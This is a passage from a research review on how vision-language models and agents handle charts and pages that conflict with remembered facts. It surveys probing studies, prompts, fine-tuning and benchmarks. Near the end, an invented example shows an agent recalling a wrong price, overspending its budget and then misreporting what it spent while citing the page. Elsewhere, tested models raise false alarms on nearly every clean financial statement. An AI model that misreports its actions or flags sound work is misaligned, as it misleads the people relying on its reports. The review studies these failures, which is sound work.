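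The evidence is weaker for counts. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied pictures such as an ostrich with three legs. When Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual count, a probe had favoured the true count at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. In the remaining cases, the model may never have counted correctly.

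#### Present but perhaps not usable

The third premise is the hardest to support. A probe is a separate classifier trained with the correct answers, so it may succeed by relying on a pattern that the model does not use. For instance, a probe can tell a blue banana from a yellow one from any trace of hue in the model's internal state, even if the model has not connected that hue with the banana or with the word "blue".

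Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to go beyond probes by changing the model's internal states. While a model processed an image of a blue banana, they replaced the states of all its tokens at one layer with those from an image of a yellow banana. Between 60% and 84% of the answers changed from the pictured colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last token's state changed at most 1% of the answers.

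This result shows that the image tokens still carried the colour at that layer and that the answer depended on them, but not that memory had displaced what the model saw. The transplanted states came from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" was an accurate reading of them. To show displacement, an experiment would have to start with a picture of a blue banana that the model calls yellow, and change the answer to "blue" without supplying the colour from another source.

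Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on counts in the 3B model, moving only the last token's state from the run on the edited picture to the run on the original. Moving it had little effect until about two thirds of the way through the layers. They infer that the evidence is available early but influences the answer late. However, later layers can still read the image tokens directly, so it is not surprising that moving the last token's state alone has little effect in earlier layers.

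Their figures also suggest that the edits had little effect on this model's answers. When they moved the state at the last layer, which reproduces the model's full response to the edited picture, the odds of the true count against the usual one rose by only about 35% on average. The model may have detected the extra leg but not used it, or it may have barely detected it.

#### How much can better use of the image recover?

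If the right answer were present in the model but outweighed by the remembered one, pushing the model towards the image should correct many of its errors. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added the average difference between recoloured and original pictures to the internal states of three models. With the best method and layer for each model, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points, a net correction of roughly 15% to 30% of the errors.

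Alzahrani and colleagues tried the same idea on counting. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted received 35% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. They therefore increased some heads' attention to those parts in 14 open models. Accuracy on edited images rose by an average of 3.3 points with the best of 12 settings for each model, and answers with the usual count fell by 4.0 points.

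They argue that this intervention adds no information, and so shows that the model had the evidence but underused it. But the intervention relied on boxes that people had drawn around the relevant parts, which is a substantial hint when part of the task is to find the legs. The gain was also small compared with the 42-point fall in accuracy.

Other changes helped about as much. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal contributes to the error. Warning that some images had been altered also added 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

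These gains support the claim for some errors, but small gains don't rule it out for the rest, because the interventions are crude. If a model outputs a value under slightly different conditions, that is more convincing evidence that it can use the value. CVLAT's anonymized charts provide this kind of evidence and don't require access to the model's internals.

### What researchers have found inside models reading charts

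No published study appears to have traced, layer by layer, how a model handles a chart or table that contradicts a well-known fact. The closest work looks for information in ordinary charts that models don't use, much as FaithC4's layer analysis did with scrambled words.

Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not Routed*, gave three open models 162 claims from scientific papers, with the relevant data as either a text table or an image of a chart. The models had to decide whether the data supported each claim. On simple bar charts, InternVL3-8B was right 56.2% of the time, while a probe that used the average state of all the model's tokens was right 82.7% of the time. The probes had no such advantage on tables.

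Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the charts but don't pass the information on to the point where they answer. They acknowledge that their evidence is not causal. Oddly, these probes did better on charts than on tables of the same data, so they may have picked up some cue in the chart images other than the values.

The same gap appears with documents. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) tested three models with 13 to 32 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about words, page layouts and charts, such as whether pale green is the lowest value. The best probe was more accurate than the model's own answers on every task. However, the chart probes were trained on almost 75,000 labelled examples, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

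A model can contain information about a value in a chart without having read that value. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find the coordinates of coloured points in scatter plots. The probes were 100% accurate on the image encoders of all three models tested but less accurate on the language components, with a sharp drop in LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-OneVision and LLaMA-3.2 did much better when given the correct coordinates as text.

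The points were in random positions, so the models could not answer from memory. The coordinates were present inside the model, but the language component often failed to extract them, so the errors were misreadings. If the same failure happened on a chart of famous facts, the model might fall back on memory. A probe on the encoder would still find the correct value, so the error would look as if memory had overridden what the model read.

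Qwen3-VL-32B would be a good model for a direct test, because it is open and often gave remembered values on CVLAT's charts even though it could read most of the anonymized versions. Researchers could take the charts it read correctly with neutral names but answered from memory with real ones, then switch off the heads that support remembered answers. As a control, they could switch off many random sets of heads from the same layers. If the model began to give the shown values only when the selected heads were off, that would be causal evidence of memory override on a chart.

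## How prompts, reasoning and training change which source the model follows

A new prompt or a round of training could make a model answer "Mars" about the edited planet chart for several reasons. The model may have become better at reading the chart, so that it can now tell which bubble is larger. It may have become more likely to follow images, in which case it might also say "Mars" when shown the chart and asked about the real solar system. Or it may have become better at following instructions about which source to use, so that it answers "Mars" when told to use the chart and "Jupiter" when told to use its own knowledge.

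Reading, habit and control need separate measurements. Accuracy on anonymized charts measures how well a model reads, and CVLAT's reliance index measures which source it tends to follow. Measuring control requires two answers to the same question, one when the model is told to follow the image and one when it is told not to. With only the first instruction, a model that always follows the image would appear to have perfect control.

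### Telling the model which source to trust

The easiest way to change which source the model follows is to name the source in the prompt. Lee and colleagues asked their 48 CVLAT questions again with two new prompts. In the chart-first prompt, they told the model to treat the chart's data as the ground truth. In the facts-first prompt, they told it to use its knowledge of the world wherever the chart contradicts well-established facts. The table shows the reliance index, which runs from −1 (memory) to +1 (the chart), and the difference between the scores under the two prompts.

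| Model | Facts-first prompt | Ordinary prompt | Chart-first prompt | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.839 | +0.892 | +0.920 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.497 | +0.669 | +0.910 | 1.41 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −0.687 | +0.325 | +0.711 | 1.40 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.268 | +0.172 | +0.784 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.354 | +0.310 | +0.405 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.537 | +0.247 | +0.185 | 0.72 |
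| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −0.081 | +0.208 | +0.548 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.524 | −0.339 | +0.077 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.036 | −0.358 | +0.375 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.107 | −0.106 | +0.234 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.264 | −0.496 | +0.600 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.055 | +0.120 | +0.297 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.107 | +0.048 | +0.326 | 0.22 |
| Grok-4.20 | −0.473 | −0.594 | −0.262 | 0.21 |
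| Grok-4.3 | −0.263 | −0.293 | −0.127 | 0.14 |

The chart-first prompt significantly raised the index of 12 models, so it is worth trying. The facts-first prompt significantly lowered the index of only seven. For five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, both prompts significantly shifted the index in the intended direction.

Lee and colleagues class Gemini-3.1-Pro as insensitive to the chart-first prompt, while noting that its index had almost no room to rise. The label is unfortunate, because a user who wants control cares about which source the model follows once prompted. By that standard, Gemini-3.1-Pro is the best of the 15 models. It followed the charts when told to and switched to the facts more completely than any other model.

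The chart-first prompt made no detectable difference to how often GPT-5.5 followed the charts overall, though there was plenty of room for an increase. On one question, which asks whether IBM's second-quarter revenue is larger than Facebook's, GPT-5.5 gave the chart's answer 100% of the time with neutral names and 97% of the time with the real ones. When told to follow the chart, it did so only 29% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on what it knows even when it can read the chart. But a fixed preference for facts can't fully explain this result, because GPT-5.5 nearly always followed this chart without the instruction. The chart-first prompt mentions conflicts with real-world knowledge three times, which may have drawn the model's attention to the real figures.

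The two Grok models stayed below zero even with the chart-first prompt. They also did worst on the anonymized charts, so the instruction to trust the chart may have helped little because they had trouble reading it.

#### Why Qwen moved the wrong way

The facts-first prompt moved Qwen3-VL-32B towards the charts, from −0.496 to +0.264. The median length of its answers also grew from 7 tokens to 212. It had replied with little more than a letter, but now typically began by describing the chart, including the values it showed. Qwen3-VL-235B changed in the same way, with its median growing from 3 tokens to 136.

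Lee and colleagues call this "deliberation activation". They suggest that the model has to read the chart to check whether it contradicts the facts, and that the values it writes down then influence its answer. They give two reasons for caution. The facts-first instruction applies only if the model detects a contradiction, whereas the chart-first instruction always applies. Qwen may also not have learned some of the facts well enough to use them when told to.

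They propose comparing conditional and unconditional versions of both instructions, and looking at the model's internal states. It would also be easy to vary the length of the answer separately from the instruction:

1. Use the facts-first prompt but make the model reply with a single letter. If writing about the chart causes the shift, most of the shift should disappear.
2. Use the ordinary prompt but ask for a description of the chart before the answer. The model should now move towards the chart, although nobody has mentioned facts.
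3. Ask for an equally long description of something irrelevant, such as the chart's fonts. If the model still moves towards the chart, the extra text matters more than the values in it.

### Asking the model to explain its steps

Some evidence already exists on the second of those tests, though not from charts that contradict known facts. Lee and colleagues ran VLAT and its randomized version, reVLAT, with an "explain" prompt that required the model to describe where it looked, list the values it found and explain its calculation before choosing a letter. Most of the models had their built-in reasoning turned off, so they often could work through a chart only when given this prompt.

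| Model | VLAT, letter only | VLAT, explained | reVLAT, letter only | reVLAT, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 44% | 78% | 34% | 72% |
| Grok-4.20 | 38% | 75% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67% | 82% | 54% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 94% | 66% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 95% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 72% | 68% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 83% | 80% | 73% |

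The gains are very large for the Grok models. If explaining their steps lets these models read the charts, much of their apparent preference for facts on CVLAT might go away. Lee and colleagues didn't run CVLAT with the explain prompt, so this is untested.

The difference between VLAT and reVLAT scores shrank from 14 points to 6 for GPT-5.5, and from an average of about 8 points to 2 for the seven open models. We would expect this if writing down the values made recall less important, but reVLAT scores also had more room to improve.

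Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about three questions out of 53 on each test, and Haiku lost two or three. The cause is unclear, but it may be the prompt's first step, which asks for the model's "eye fixation points". A model has no eye fixations to report, so it may invent some details and then reason from them.

### Reasoning that starts from a false value

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, with the image still available. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested whether models use the image to correct a false statement in that reasoning. They wrote the first sentence of the reasoning themselves and let ten open models continue it.

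The 3,000 questions cover photographs, maths problems and charts. One chart shows a company's revenue by business segment, and the question asks for one segment's total revenue for 2019 and 2020. The correct answer is $0.46 billion, but the false sentence misstates the 2019 figure, which makes the total $0.57 billion.

Lyu and colleagues counted only the questions that a model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. On charts, the ten models averaged 96% correct on these questions after a neutral sentence about examining the image. After a false sentence, they averaged 69% correct, and 20% of their answers were the ones that the false value implied. Gemma-4-26B still answered 98.5% correctly after a false sentence, while ERNIE-4.5-VL answered only 38.7% correctly.

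Models did worse on photographs, where only 50% of answers were correct after a false sentence. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false chart value clashes with the printed evidence and gives an unusual result, whereas a wrong colour for a bathroom wall is as plausible as the right one. Replacing the chart image with its data table as text also raised the average from 69% to 79%, though two of the models did worse with the table.

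The researchers supplied the false values, so the models were not overriding the charts from memory. But the experiment shows how a remembered value could spread through a long answer. If a model begins by writing that Jupiter is the largest planet, it may reason from that sentence without comparing the bubbles in the chart. A remembered value might be harder to correct than an invented one, since the model's training would support it.

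The wording of the false sentence also mattered. On a subset of the chart questions, nine of the ten models scored up to 18 points lower when it began "Looking at the image". Models seem less likely to check the image again after writing that they have looked at it.

People who read the reasoning would often miss the conflict between the false statement and the image. Two language models checked a sample of 3,000 responses for reasoning that mentioned a conflict with the image. Among the responses that ended in the false answer, one model found such a mention in 2% and the other in 7%. More than half of the correct responses used the right value without mentioning the false statement.

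#### A reminder to check

Lyu and colleagues tested a reminder as a remedy, following the inserted sentence with: "Let me check this condition against the image." On charts, this raised ERNIE-4.5-VL's share of correct answers from 44% to 74% and InternVL3.5-8B's from 60% to 85%. Four of the ten models got worse, including Qwen3.6-35B, which fell from 83% to 69%. The average gain was about 7 points.

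The reminder also lowered average accuracy on charts when the inserted sentence was true, from 100% to 89%. The 100% is guaranteed, because Lyu and colleagues had selected questions that each model got right with the true sentence. A repeat run without the reminder would probably have scored slightly lower. But Qwen3.6-35B fell to 80%, which is too large a drop to dismiss in this way. In one case it confirmed that the true sentence matched the chart and then answered "True", when the correct answer was the difference between two values.

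#### Training on corrections

Strengthening the models' attention to the image changed the results by less than 5 points, but training helped InternVL3.5-8B much more. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it and MiMo-VL-7B on examples in which the reasoning checks a false statement against the image and corrects it. On new chart questions, the share of correct answers after a false statement rose from 60% to 90% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 91% to 94% for MiMo-VL-7B. InternVL3.5-8B also reached 91% with the "Looking at the image" wording, which had not appeared in its training.

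Training on corrections improved MiMo-VL-7B's score on chart questions by 3 points over the untrained model. Lyu and colleagues instead measure the benefit against control copies, which they trained on true statements about the same items, and that comparison gives a gain of 30 points. The 3-point figure is fairer because the control training damaged the model. The control copy ran out of space before finishing its answer on 97 of 250 chart questions, compared with four for the untrained model. Among finished answers, the control copy was right 95% of the time and the copy trained on corrections 94%.

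There was little sign that training had made the models reject true statements. When the inserted statement was true, accuracy over all 250 chart questions rose from 73% to 86% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 86% to 89% for MiMo-VL-7B.

### Extracting the data first

A user can ask the model to turn the chart into a table and answer from that. In *Charts-of-Thought*, Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025) gave models a prompt with four steps: extract the data, sort them, verify them against the chart, and then analyse them. Scores on VLAT, a test of visualization literacy, rose by 21.8% for GPT-4.5, 13.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.4% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the prompt also helped on redrawn charts. They cite an earlier test in which GPT-4 answered 87% of chart questions correctly with the underlying data and 31% without it. For a model of that generation, most of the difficulty was in reading the numbers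 off the chart.

A model can also extract the table several times. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), a program aligns the extracted tables and takes the median for each cell. It stops once the combined table has settled, and it reports the spread of the separate readings as a measure of uncertainty. On a new set of World Bank charts, with about seven times as many data points as those in ChartQA, this improved accuracy by up to 23% in relative terms. The drawback is that the model has to read every chart several times.

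Taking the median of several answers removes occasional slips, but not an error the model makes every time. If a bar shows 40 and the model answers 60 from memory each time, the median is also 60.

| Cause of the errors | Five readings | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional misreading | 40, 41, 55, 40, 38 | 40 | Wide |
| Memory | 60, 60, 59, 60, 61 | 60 | Narrow |

In the second row, the combined value is wrong, but its narrow spread makes it look reliable. World Bank figures are public, so a model could have memorised some of them, which would raise its score on these unedited charts.

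Zooming in and cropping have a similar weakness. They can make a small label or axis mark legible, which should reduce misreading, but they don't change the names that prompt the model to recall a fact. Cheng and colleagues' reversed UML diagrams still misled models when drawn at up to twice the size.

An agent might make better use of cropping by covering the country names on a chart with neutral labels, extracting the values, and then restoring the names. This might help Qwen3-VL-32B a lot, because it did much better on CVLAT's charts with neutral names than with real ones. But the agent would have to find and match the labels reliably, since a mistake would attach every value to the wrong country.

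### Training on pairs of edited charts

Ordinary training shows a model one chart at a time, which does little to teach it to detect small differences. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of charts that look alike but have different answers. To make the pairs, they had GPT-5 edit the plotting code of 10,000 synthetic charts, changing only what the answer depended on.

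In a simple pair, the question is "Which bar is higher?" The answer is A on the original chart and B on the edited one. Let *gain* be the log probability that the model gives to an answer after training, minus the log probability that it gave before. The training tries to increase two differences:

text difference = gain(A, original chart) − gain(B, original chart)

image difference = gain(A, original chart) − gain(A, edited chart)

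The text difference rewards the model for preferring A to B when it sees the original chart. A model could achieve that by learning to answer A whatever the chart shows. The image difference discourages this because it doesn't increase when A becomes equally likely on both charts.

Bao and colleagues kept the 4,000 pairs whose edits were easiest to see and trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On CharXiv's scientific charts, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 68.9% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 68.0% to 72.8% for InternVL3.5 and from 73.6% to 75.4% for Qwen3-VL. On ChartQA, only Qwen2.5-VL improved noticeably, by 4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 charts raised Qwen2.5-VL's CharXiv accuracy to only 65.1%.

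The training takes little compute, about 40 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors, not counting the work of editing 10,000 charts with GPT-5. The choice of pairs matters. When Bao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on the half of the pairs with the subtlest edits, it scored 61.8%, almost the same as before training. They also used CharXiv to decide how many pairs to keep, so the gains on CharXiv may be slightly overstated.

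This is good evidence that the models read charts better, but much weaker evidence that they would follow a chart against their memory, because the five benchmarks are ordinary chart-reading tests and the edits did not have to contradict anything well known. The obvious next step is to run CVLAT before and after the training. If only reading has improved, scores on the anonymized charts should rise about as much as scores on the charts with real names.

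Bao and colleagues changed only the language model, not the image encoder. According to *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, fine-tuning helps a language model extract more from the encoder's output, but the encoder remains a serious limit. Training the encoder as well reduced the problem.

### Training a model to use either source

Making a model follow images more closely isn't always an improvement. The models that called strawberries blue when asked about strawberries in general already followed the image too much. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called WhatIfVis that penalises models for following the image too much or too little. It has 3,049 examples, each with an image that contradicts common knowledge, such as a watermelon with a red rind. None of the images is a chart.

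The model answers each question twice, once when told to consider only the image and once when told to ignore it. For the watermelon, the right answers are "red" and "green". Pair accuracy gives the model credit only if it is right both times. In the main results, the model is right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other one.

Six open models from three families averaged 14.7%, below the 25% or so expected from random guessing, because they usually favoured the same answer whatever the instruction. Li and colleagues also report average accuracy under each instruction, which lets us work out how often this happened.

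| Answers favoured under the two instructions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 14.7% | 52.7% |
| Image answer both times | 31.0% | 9.8% |
| Remembered answer both times | 54.2% | 35.7% |
| Wrong both times | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Before fine-tuning, changing the instruction did not change the models' favoured answer in 85% of cases. Li and colleagues then trained the models on 1,136 examples with both instructions. Pair accuracy rose from 8.2% to 35.9% on a stricter score, which requires the model to write the exact answer under both instructions. The most common failure after training was still to give the remembered answer when told to use the image.

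The training made the models better at giving the remembered answer when told to ignore the image, raising their accuracy from 68.9% to 88.4%. Their accuracy when told to use the image rose slightly less, from 45.7% to 62.5%. These results don't rule out a loss of other knowledge, because WhatIfVis only covers facts its own images contradict.

The training examples were all of one kind, mostly about where things are or what surrounds them, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The new skill carried over well to questions about size and colour, with pair accuracy close to 80% on colour. It carried over much less to counting, and hardly at all to judging which of two objects on a balance is heavier. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to the extra inference those questions need. If they are right, similar training might help a model judge which of two bars is taller but help less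 with reading a value off a crowded axis.

Researchers also steered the models without any instruction, by learning one direction in each model's internal state and setting its value to favour either the image or memory. This gave a pair accuracy of 37.7%, compared with 5.9% for random directions. This method requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a commercial model couldn't use it.

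It was far easier to control whether the models used the source when it was text rather than an image. When a sentence stating the same false fact replaced the image, the untrained models reached a pair accuracy of 43.4% and the fine-tuned ones 86.3%. The models ignored a sentence about as well as an image, so almost all of the difference came from following the source when told to. The untrained models did this 73.9% of the time with a sentence and 45.7% with an image. The comparison favours text because the sentence states the answer outright, while the model has to find it in the image.

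This is a reason to extract a chart's data before telling a model which source to use, but the extracted table has to be correct. If the model writes a remembered value into the table, later steps will treat that value as chart data, and an instruction to trust the chart will make them rely on it more.

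## When an agent should follow a page, doubt it or report the conflict

Most of the tests described so far count the shown value as the correct answer. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The question asks what is on the page.
2. The page is the authority for the task.
3. The model has read the page correctly.

If all three premises hold, a model should answer "Mars" about the edited planet chart, even if it remembers a different answer. Researchers can make the second premise true by deciding that the chart counts, and they can check the third because they know what they drew. An agent that reads dashboards, reports and web pages for someone can't assume any of the three.

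The best objection to the first premise is that "Which planet has the larger diameter?" doesn't mention the chart, so the person asking may want to know about the actual planets. But attaching a chart usually implies that the question is about the chart, and the people who took CVLAT mostly answered from the chart without being told to. The objection is stronger for agents because they often get tasks instead of questions. Someone who tells an agent to order from the cheaper supplier wants the one that will charge less, even if a comparison chart shows otherwise.

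The second premise fails when a page is outdated, mistaken or dishonest. An agent may also not receive the page that a person would see. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) finds that some sites send different content to a program that identifies itself as an AI agent than to a browser. Models can also accept false information too readily. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models received corrupted results from their tools. They adopted 68.0% of the corrupted web search results on average, and the corrupted results often replaced answers that the models had got right without tools. But a model's memory is also a poor authority, since it comes without a date or a source that anyone can check. If a page looks wrong, the agent should usually look for a better source, such as the original company filing, before it relies on its memory.

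A value that contradicts a well-known fact is a sign that the model may have misread the page. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 charts of familiar facts, and 20 of them contradict those facts. If the agent reads those 20 correctly but misreads 1% of the rest in a way that looks like a contradiction, it will find about 120 apparent contradictions, about 100 of which are its own mistakes. Every chart in CVLAT contradicts a fact, so a model that never doubts its reading loses nothing there.

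This is a good reason to read the chart again, but not to answer from memory. If a second reading repeats one mistake in ten, about 10 mistakes remain alongside the 20 real contradictions. A value that still conflicts with memory is then twice as likely to be on the chart as to be a misreading.

### Four pages that contradict memory

The premises give different results for different pages. The examples in this table are invented.

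| Page | Is it the authority? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's page gives a price that has risen since the model's training | Yes, because the shop sets the price | Use the shown price |
| A what-if spreadsheet doubles a company's real sales | Yes, within the scenario | Use the shown figure and label it as part of a scenario |
| A dashboard has a misplaced decimal point and shows sales of €42 million instead of €4.2 million | Usually, but not for this figure | Give the shown figure, flag it and check it before acting |
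| A forged statement inflates a company's profit | Only for what the forger wrote | Give the shown figure, flag it and find the original |

The page showing the price is newer than the agent's memory, so a warning about the old price would be unnecessary. A greater danger is that the agent never looks at the page. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight frontier models with web search on people who had recently died or left office. When asked whether a particular person was still alive, the agents were right at least 96.5% of the time in nearly every set-up at high reasoning effort. When asked for recommendations, such as veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword, they were typically 27.5 percentage points less accurate because they recommended people who had died.

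Phukan and colleagues also found that in 13 of 15 set-ups, over 75% of the failures about deaths came from agents that had not searched to check whether the person was alive. The researchers kept only requests for which the agent named the person every time without search, so these are cases where the agent has a strong answer from memory. A habit of following pages doesn't help an agent that doesn't realise it needs to look for one.

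The spreadsheet contradicts the facts on purpose, so an agent that "corrected" it would ruin the calculation. The risk is that a later step drops the label and treats the doubled sales as real.

Even a vague memory of the company's size helps with the dashboard, because the error is a factor of ten. Other figures on the screen may show that the number is wrong, for instance if the year's total is smaller than the month's. The agent should also enlarge the number, since it may have overlooked a decimal point. It should not silently change the figure to €4.2 million, because that would hide the fault from the people who could fix it.

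The forged statement is the hardest case because it can look just like the price change. In both, a number on the page differs from the one in memory. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists outdated data, false data and misuse of a tool among the causes of such disagreements. An agent can't tell which cause applies from the disagreement alone, so it needs evidence about the page, such as who published it, when, and whether an independent source agrees.

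For the dashboard and the forgery, what the page shows differs from what is true. An agent can report both without contradicting itself by saying that the dashboard shows €42 million but actual sales were probably about €4.2 million. It may mislead readers if it gives only one number without saying whether that is the displayed figure or its estimate of actual sales.

### Giving the shown value and flagging the conflict

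A model could answer the planet question with "Mars on this chart, although Jupiter is larger in reality." This third response adds one sentence for the reader and is useful whether the chart is wrong or the model has misread it, so the model doesn't have to determine which before reporting the conflict.

Models seem to rarely report a conflict unless someone asks them to. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 542 factual questions, both on their own and with an answer from a tool that was sometimes wrong. Two of the researchers read 120 responses in which the tool had been wrong, and none mentioned the disagreement. The models had to answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged comments. When the same two researchers judged 100 conflicts without knowing which source was right, they generally preferred a response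 that reported the disagreement.

The study also shows that counting which source a model follows isn't enough. When the tool was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the four models trained to follow instructions used the tool's answer 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. When the tool was wrong and the model was right, they kept their own answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. A score based only on how often a model follows the tool would count accepting a wrong answer as a success. These tools returned text, which models tend to follow more readily than images, so the rates may not apply to charts.

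There are good arguments against flagging. Much of what a model remembers is out of date, so it could attach a warning to every price and officeholder, and readers would soon ignore the warnings. A program that accepts only a number may have nowhere to put a comment. Asking for flags can also make a model less useful. When Varlamov and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that it could withhold its answer and report the disagreement, the share of cases in which it followed a correct tool fell from 88% to 24%.

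That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt let the model report the conflict instead of answering. A fairer test would also require the model to give the shown value. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, models that were prompted to verify results adopted fewer corrupted ones and largely kept their accuracy when the results were correct. Reporting a conflict seems worthwhile when the difference is large, someone will act on the answer and the remembered fact is stable, such as the diameter of Jupiter rather than last year's price of a laptop.

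Forced-choice tests give no credit for noticing or reporting a conflict. CVLAT accepts a single letter, so a model that chooses the letter for Mars gets the same score whether or not it noticed the false diameters. A model that chooses Omit to signal its doubts scores lower. Training on scores like these would not reward models for reporting conflicts. A better test would score reading the shown value and reporting the conflict separately, and would include unedited charts to count false alarms.

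### Scientific figures with false captions

Open-ended answers make it possible to give that credit. In August 2026, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, released SciFigBench, which tests eight models on 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. They divide a model's behaviour into three parts:

- *Admittance* is acknowledging that part of a figure is unreadable when the rest of the figure gives no way to recover it.
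- *Resistance* is rejecting misleading context, such as a false caption, a false premise in a question, or a question that the figure can't answer.
- *Inductance* is correctly inferring a hidden part from what remains, such as a missing number on an evenly spaced axis.

For the caption probes, GPT-4o rewrote the captions of 100 figures. It kept about 70% of each caption accurate and inserted two or three false claims about minor details, with numbers off by 20% to 40%. The models then described each figure with its false caption in the prompt. For each false claim, GPT-4o judged whether the description agreed with the caption or the image, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of claims on which the model followed the image, excluding claims it didn't mention.

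Other questions contained a wrong number. One put a method's factual errors at about 20, though the chart shows 14, and asked for a comparison with another method. A model scored 1 for rejecting the number, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for accepting it.

| Model | Followed image over caption | Score on wrong-number questions | Admitted that a label was unreadable | Correct when it inferred a hidden label |
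|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0.91 | 71% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 0.75 | 8% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74% | 0.76 | 19% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54% | 0.64 | 15% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 0.44 | 7% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 0.24 | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30% | 0.37 | 7% | 24% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5% | 0.04 | 5% | 15% |

These conflicts are between a figure and the text supplied with it, so the results don't measure how often memory would override a figure. But they show that two models can follow the image equally often and still behave very differently when they can't see it. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer for 96% of the unreadable labels, so a confident answer from it is poor evidence that it has read the page, which is the third premise.

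The two resistance scores also measure different things. A model gets full marks on the caption probes for describing the image correctly, even if it never mentions that the caption is wrong, but on the wrong-number questions it must openly reject the false number. The second method would suit an edited planet chart much better, with the model's remembered fact replacing the number in the question.

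### Finding errors in financial statements

An agent that checks accounts has to report real conflicts without raising false alarms. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested this with the financial statements of 43 large American companies. The main comparison used 43 clean statements and 62 that each contained one altered figure, all supplied as text. The models had to decide whether the figures were consistent with one another, and their prompt listed common accounting relationships to check.

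Nine of the 14 complete runs flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements as wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged every one. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, flagged none of them and found all 62 errors, but the formatting of the altered figures made some errors easier to find. For example, a figure might read $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors, again with no false alarms.

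GPT-4.1 found every error but also flagged 41 of the 43 clean statements, which is too many false alarms for a checker to be useful. If 10 statements in 1,000 contained an error, a model with those rates would flag about 950 of the 1,000, and only about 1% of its flags would be right. An ordinary program that checked 15 fixed relationships raised no false alarms and found 32 of the 62 errors.

The models have probably seen these companies' filings, and Panda suggests that remembered figures could help them find an altered number but could also cause false alarms on clean statements. The first effect is plausible, but the second is less so because the clean statements contain the real figures, which an accurate memory would match. Memory would cause a false alarm only if it were wrong or came from another year or a later restatement. Panda didn't test either effect, and proposes using invented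 companies or filings published after the models' training.

GPT-4.1's explanations point to another cause. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, it had found a real difference, which arose because the simplified statements left out some lines. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and objected that total current assets were $35.0 billion, but the statement had omitted the other current assets. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake by listing simplified sums to check.

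Internal checks would not catch a careful forger, who would change the related figures together so that the statement still added up. Only the original filing, or a memory of it, would then reveal the change. Remembered figures are most valuable in this case, because they give the agent a reason to fetch the original.

### How one recalled number spreads through an agent's work

An agent that recalls a number instead of reading it goes on to act on the error, while a model answering a single question only gives a wrong answer. In an invented example, an agent has to order 100 monitors if they cost no more than €20,000 in total. The supplier's page shows €210 each, which puts the order over the limit, but the model remembers €180, which puts it under.

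1. The agent opens the page and writes "price: €180" in its notes.
2. It multiplies by 100 and gets €18,000.
3. It compares this with the budget and decides that the order is affordable.
4. It places the order, which costs €21,000.
5. It reports that it spent €18,000 and cites the supplier's page as the source.

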